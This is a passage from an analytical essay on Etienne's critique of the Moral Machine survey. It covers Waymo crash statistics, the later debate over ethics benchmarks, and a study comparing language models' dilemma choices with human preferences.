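Rigley thinks that the article "starts to unravel" in its second part. In her view, Etienne moves from an interesting question, how hard it is to put human ethical decisions into a form a computer can use, to opposing driverless cars altogether. She finds these arguments less compelling and adds that the difficulty of encoding ethical decisions doesn't mean autonomous systems will never take part in them. She is right about the three arguments, none of which shows that the cars would do more harm than good. But Etienne doesn't need to show that to resist lighter regulation, because a car can be safer than a human driver and still need close supervision.

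### Waymo's safety record

When Etienne's article came out, there was little direct evidence about how safe driverless cars were. In June 2020 only two companies had permits to test cars without a driver in California, and none had a permit to deploy them. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since collected far more data. In September 2026 it said its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

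Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the difference comes to 841 crashes over 271 million driverless miles. That implies Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists, so Waymo's cars do not seem to be shifting risk onto cyclists as in the example above. Waymo calculated these figures itself, though, and Loupia cautions that they depend on the method.

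In an independent study, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same cities. They counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The institute reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent and that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often.

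The Waymo figures in this comparison come from few crashes. Of 736 reported crashes, the researchers judged about 22 per cent serious enough to count, and only 64 of those happened in driverless operation, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). In 31 of the 64, the Waymo had no occupants to hurt, which may explain part of the difference in injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the Austin sample was small. The institute estimates that people never report about half of all crashes to the police, so the true human rate is hard to know.

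Even so, the two analyses are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where the company operates them. They are weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries, and they provide little evidence about other companies' cars.

The IIHS accepts that the cars are safer on their present limited scale but still wants better federal monitoring. Its president, David Harkey, said that the authorities' current method of collecting crash data is too weak to keep track of the cars if companies deploy them on a large scale.

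California tightened its rules soon afterwards. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. An incident like this would not appear in crash statistics. The cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, so the state restricted them where they had failed without giving up the benefits elsewhere. People who argue that strict rules lead to more deaths overlook this option.

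### Whether the dilemmas distract people

Martinho and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, partly test Etienne's complaint that the Moral Machine distracts people from surveillance and hacking. They compared 238 scientific papers on the ethics of autonomous vehicles with the 86 industry documents, which came from 29 of the 66 companies with permits to test in California. More than half of the papers referred to the trolley problem, but none of the company documents discussed such dilemmas. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other of the 21 ethical issues on the researchers' list.

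The dilemmas evidently took up a lot of scholars' attention, but these documents show little sign that they distracted the companies. The result also counts somewhat against Etienne's 2021 charge that people use ethical discourse to distract the public, because carmakers would have had the most to gain from such a distraction and did not bring the dilemmas up in these documents.

The comparison has limits. The companies wrote these reports for investors, customers and regulators, so the reports may not reflect what their engineers worry about. The category of safety and cybersecurity also combines hacking with ordinary road safety, so a company could score on it by writing only about collision avoidance. The researchers found the scientific papers by searching for words such as "ethics" and "moral", which would miss much of the technical research on hacking. A count of papers also cannot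 show what the scholars would have written about if they had ignored the trolley problem.

Other writers share Etienne's worry. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that a driverless car makes a long series of decisions from incomplete sensor readings, never a single choice with known results. Each time, it estimates which action will earn the most reward over time. Engineers define that reward, deciding, for instance, how to trade comfort against saving energy. Roff thinks these everyday choices deserve more attention than rare tragedies. She also asks whether shared cars will bring surveillance of their passengers, and whether deliveries by driverless car will mainly help people who already live near good shops. Her examples make a good case that these questions matter, but she does not measure how much attention the trolley problem has taken from them.

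Furey and Hill make nearly the opposite complaint, that the Moral Machine puts people off driverless cars. They think it presents a false choice between a moral car, which saves as many people as possible, and a car that protects one's family. Most people don't believe morality is only about numbers. Most think it is wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others, and permissible to refuse to sacrifice one's own children for five strangers. Furey and Hill conclude that the moral car and the car people want to buy can be the same, and that the survey has created needless resistance which will lead to deaths if nobody corrects it.

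They overstate how narrow the survey was, since its respondents did not decide by the number of lives saved alone. Their evidence of harm is also thin. They note that public attention to the ethics of self-driving cars rose sharply around 2016, when the Moral Machine began, and that it was once the top Google result on the subject. That suggests many people came across it, but not that it made them less willing to ride in a driverless car.

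## Etienne's later proposals and how the article has been used

The 2020 article seems to offer few remedies. According to Rigley, Etienne wants human drivers to keep the decisions that the voting-based system would give to cars, and he thinks surveillance and hacking deserve more attention. She reports no rule for a car without a driver. He later made proposals on that question and more general remarks on how to improve AI ethics, some of which fit poorly with the article.

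### Defensive and offensive ethics

In his 2021 statement for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Etienne distinguishes "defensive ethics", which deals with the dangers of AI, from "offensive ethics", which is about how people can use AI to improve the world. He thinks most work in the field is defensive. It helps people avoid the worst options but not choose among the others. Under Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, for instance, engineers know what to leave out of a car's software, but they still have to decide how much room the car should give a cyclist.

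Etienne says his main research is on the offensive side. By his own definition, though, the 2020 article is mostly defensive, and so is his appeal, at the end of his statement, for help in warning people about driverless cars.

Etienne had noticed that computational social scientists use very complex models but often put little thought into how they collect, label and interpret their data. He complains that some assume a large dataset is worth more than a brilliant philosophical argument, even if the dataset is badly built. He explains that the primary goal of his work on autonomous vehicles was to raise awareness of the dangers of this way of thinking. The cars were therefore largely an example in a dispute about method, which fits the article's subtitle, *A Case Study of Autonomous Vehicles*. According to the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, he also introduced the industry as an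 important case study for AI ethics in his 2019 Oxford seminar.

The Moral Machine illustrates his complaint. Millions of answers to its dilemmas could not show how many people would rather treat men and women equally, because the dilemmas never offered that choice. Bigman and Gray added that option and found out with a far smaller sample. But this also shows that a better survey, as well as a philosophical argument, may correct the flaws of a badly designed survey.

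Etienne expects regulation, education and the market to shape AI ethics. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute report, he writes that once lawmakers have turned ethical principles into law, ethicists can leave privacy and transparency to legal scholars and turn to deeper questions. He considers both concepts primarily legal. That seems too quick, since someone has to decide how much a taxi company may record of its passengers before a lawyer can write the rule, and that decision is partly ethical.

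On education, he wants ethicists to help technology workers question what they do and pressure their employers, if necessary as whistle-blowers. He believes these workers are interested, and they have the information and the position to do it. Ruth Starkman, who teaches writing and ethics at Stanford, is less confident in the same Montreal AI Ethics Institute report. She thinks the real obstacle is the institution that employs the engineers, and she cites the fate of Google's AI ethics team as proof that people who speak up remain vulnerable. If she is right, teaching engineers to notice a problem will achieve little unless they can report it without losing their jobs.

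Etienne hopes that ethical behaviour will become a strong competitive advantage in the market, or even a condition of staying in business. Otherwise, he warns, AI ethics may only supply companies with slogans. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, give a reason to doubt that the market will reward the right behaviour. Suppose the ethical choice in a crash is to swerve into a barrier, killing the passenger instead of five pedestrians. Buyers may still prefer a car that always puts its passengers first, and a company that wants to sell cars will then build that one. Competition can push companies to prevent crashes, since customers want that anyway, but it works much less well when customers gain at the expense of people outside the car. Etienne has to rely on the law in those cases.

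### Common rules instead of personal settings

In 2022 Etienne proposed a role-based approach to crashes that a driverless car cannot avoid. He argues that legislators should choose one set of ethical settings for everyone, rather than leaving the choice to each user. In his view, the car should act according to the rights of the people involved, regardless of their number or personal traits.

There is a good case against personal settings. If buyers would choose a car that always protects its passengers, as LaCroix and Luccioni suspect, many users would presumably choose a setting that does the same. Pedestrians would then bear the risk without a say in the decision. The people who set a common rule are at least accountable to pedestrians as well.

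In one Moral Machine scene, three elderly people are crossing against the signal in front of a car carrying a man, a woman and a boy. The voting-based system would count the boy's youth in his favour, while a decision based on rights would ignore everybody's age. It could still take into account that the pedestrians are breaking a traffic rule, or that the passengers are using a machine that puts others in danger. The first consideration favours the passengers and the second favours the pedestrians, so legislators would have to rank them. Once they had, adding two more people to the crossing would not change the outcome.

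Many people would find that last result hard to accept. Most participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted to save more lives even when they could choose to ignore the numbers. Etienne can reply that a popular preference isn't necessarily right, which was his first objection to the survey. But he would then need to argue that five people's rights count for no more than one person's.

The proposal is harder to reconcile with his earlier view that machines should not make such decisions at all. Arguably, a car following a legislated rule doesn't decide anything, because the legislators have already decided. That would make the two positions consistent but weaken his objection that automated decisions break the chain of responsibility. People would also have chosen the 23 weights in the voting-based system, or at least chosen to use them, and could answer for that choice. Etienne could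 still argue that counting clicks is a bad way to arrive at a rule.

Alternatively, one could say that the car does decide something, since it has to judge who is in the road and whether a crash is unavoidable, and it may have to apply the rule in a situation no legislator foresaw. But then the worry about responsibility also applies to Etienne's own proposal.

His rejection of personal settings also needs a different justification from the one he gave for leaving decisions to drivers. An owner who selects a setting is a person making a moral choice, with far more time to think than a driver in an emergency. Personal settings would therefore work fairly well if the only aim were to keep a responsible person in charge. The better reason to reject them is fairness to everyone outside the car. The later proposal therefore looks like a real change of position. It also looks like an improvement,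 because a driverless car needs some rule and "leave it to the driver" does not provide one.

### Whether asking people changes what they think

Etienne returned to surveys with Florian Cova. In *The more they think, the less they want* (2024), they consider whether studying people's attitudes to driverless cars could also help to shape those attitudes. The title suggests that thinking about the cars makes people less keen on them.

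Such an effect would be awkward for the makers of the Moral Machine, who started from the worry that citizens might refuse to switch to driverless cars. Their survey was meant to help overcome that resistance but could be adding to it. Furey and Hill suspected this, though their evidence was weak.

The reason people became less keen would matter a good deal. They might have learned something true about the cars from the survey, such as that software will sometimes have to distribute risk between people. Or they might have been misled, because thirteen dilemmas in a row, all with failed brakes and certain deaths, made a very rare kind of crash seem common. How long the effect lasts matters too, since a drop in enthusiasm that is gone the next day will hardly affect what anyone buys.

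An effect on enthusiasm would also give some support to Etienne's complaint that the Moral Machine collected first impressions. If people change their minds about the cars after some thought, they may also change their minds about whom the cars should spare. But these are different attitudes, so evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

### How other writers have used the article

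LaCroix uses the article to argue against treating moral dilemmas as benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with a way to score a system's performance on it. With the image collection ImageNet, for example, researchers can score a program by how often it labels pictures correctly. They could turn the Moral Machine into a benchmark by scoring a car on how closely its choices match the average respondent's. A high score would mean that the choices are similar, but LaCroix fears that researchers will take it to mean that the car behaves morally.

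He mentions Etienne here in a single sentence, for the view that social acceptability is a dangerous basis for machine ethics. He then sets such problems aside and makes his own argument, that the benchmark rests on a misunderstanding of what dilemmas are for.

Most people accept diverting the trolley towards one person but not pushing someone in front of it, and philosophers compare the two cases to find out why. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to help them. LaCroix argues that this kind of analysis can only explain why people who react this way do so. In his view, it doesn't establish that either act is right, and someone who reacts differently hasn't made a mistake. He concludes that moral dilemmas have no right answer "by design", so nobody can use them to check whether a machine has answered correctly.

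This claim is stronger than LaCroix needs. A question can be difficult by design and still have an answer, and a utilitarian would say that the trolley problem has one. LaCroix allows in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as tests if philosophers had established that some utility calculus was the correct moral theory. He shows that there are currently no agreed answers, which is enough to undermine the benchmark. This lack of agreement doesn't count against Etienne's 2022 proposal, because legislators can adopt a rule for good reasons without proving that it gives the one correct answer.

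LaCroix also considers a reply from people who think there are no objective moral facts. On their view, public opinion may be the closest anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. He accepts this but says it misses his point, which is that researchers often present facts about opinion as facts about morality.

LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni develop the argument in their joint paper, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in *AI and Ethics* in March 2025. They argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible because it would need correct answers, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have any. Even if such answers exist, they argue, no dataset can cover all the rare situations a machine might face. This second argument is weaker, since a driving test leaves out most of what can happen on a road and still reveals something about the driver. LaCroix and Luccioni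 would rather have researchers talk about values, because researchers would then have to say whose values they mean.

In the published version, LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a company that trains a car on Moral Machine data, gets a high score on the same data and advertises the car as more ethical than a competitor's. This is close to what Etienne calls the instrumentalisation of ethical discourse, and it is a clearer example than those in Rigley's summary. But they don't connect it with him, and in both versions they cite his article only in a footnote, as one of 38 works on trolley cases and similar dilemmas. Like Etienne, they object to deriving an "ought" from an "is", but they cite the philosophers David Hume and G. E. Moore for this objection. The similarity is therefore no evidence that he influenced them.

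*Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes* briefly reviews earlier research and credits Etienne with the view that the survey's results can improve our understanding of ethical decisions in crashes, but that we cannot impose human preferences on vehicles. This is milder than Rigley's account of the article.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), a study of the kind of AI system behind chatbots, cites Etienne twice. It lists his 2021 companion paper, *The dark side of the 'Moral Machine'*, with LaCroix's among works on the survey's limitations. It cites the 2020 article, under the date of its 2022 journal issue, as an example of the research that the survey stimulated. The study therefore treats the article as a benefit of the Moral Machine, although Etienne had complained that the survey distracted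 people from other problems.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 language models written versions of the dilemmas, between 5,000 and 50,000 for each model, and required a choice between two outcomes every time. They calculated the same nine gaps as Awad and colleagues had for human respondents. If $m_i$ is a model's gap on comparison $i$ and $h_i$ is the human one, the model's distance from human judgement is

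$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}(m_i - h_i)^2}.$$

A model that reproduced the average human preferences exactly would have a distance of 0. The closest was a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, at 0.6, while two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family were at about 2.0. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer to human preferences (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). Updates did not reliably reduce the distance. For one small model in Meta's Llama family, it rose from 0.8 to 1.6 when the company replaced version 3 with version 3.1.

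Many models showed the same preferences as people, but more strongly. GPT-4 almost always saved humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, with gaps above 0.9, compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for people. Some models reversed people's preferences on social status and fitness. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, tended to save low-status characters over high-status ones. Newer models have since replaced these, so the individual results are weak evidence about current systems.

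Bin Ahmad and Takemoto acknowledge that the dilemmas are simplistic and that a worldwide average hides differences between cultures. But they also write that "larger models generally make better ethical decisions", although they measured only agreement with the survey. Their paper cites both Etienne and LaCroix, who warn against this step from opinion to morality.

The human gaps from the original survey show what difference it makes. Imagine a model that agreed with people exactly on species, numbers, legality, passengers and swerving, but gave no weight at all to gender, fitness, social status or age. Its distance would be

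$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.16^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.49^2} \approx 0.63.$$

So a model that ignored the traits Etienne considers irrelevant would score about as well as the best of the 52, and worse than one that favoured executives over homeless people exactly as much as the respondents did. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto cite the German ethics code's demand for equal treatment regardless of demographic factors, but a model that matched the public perfectly and then began to meet that demand would score worse on their measure.
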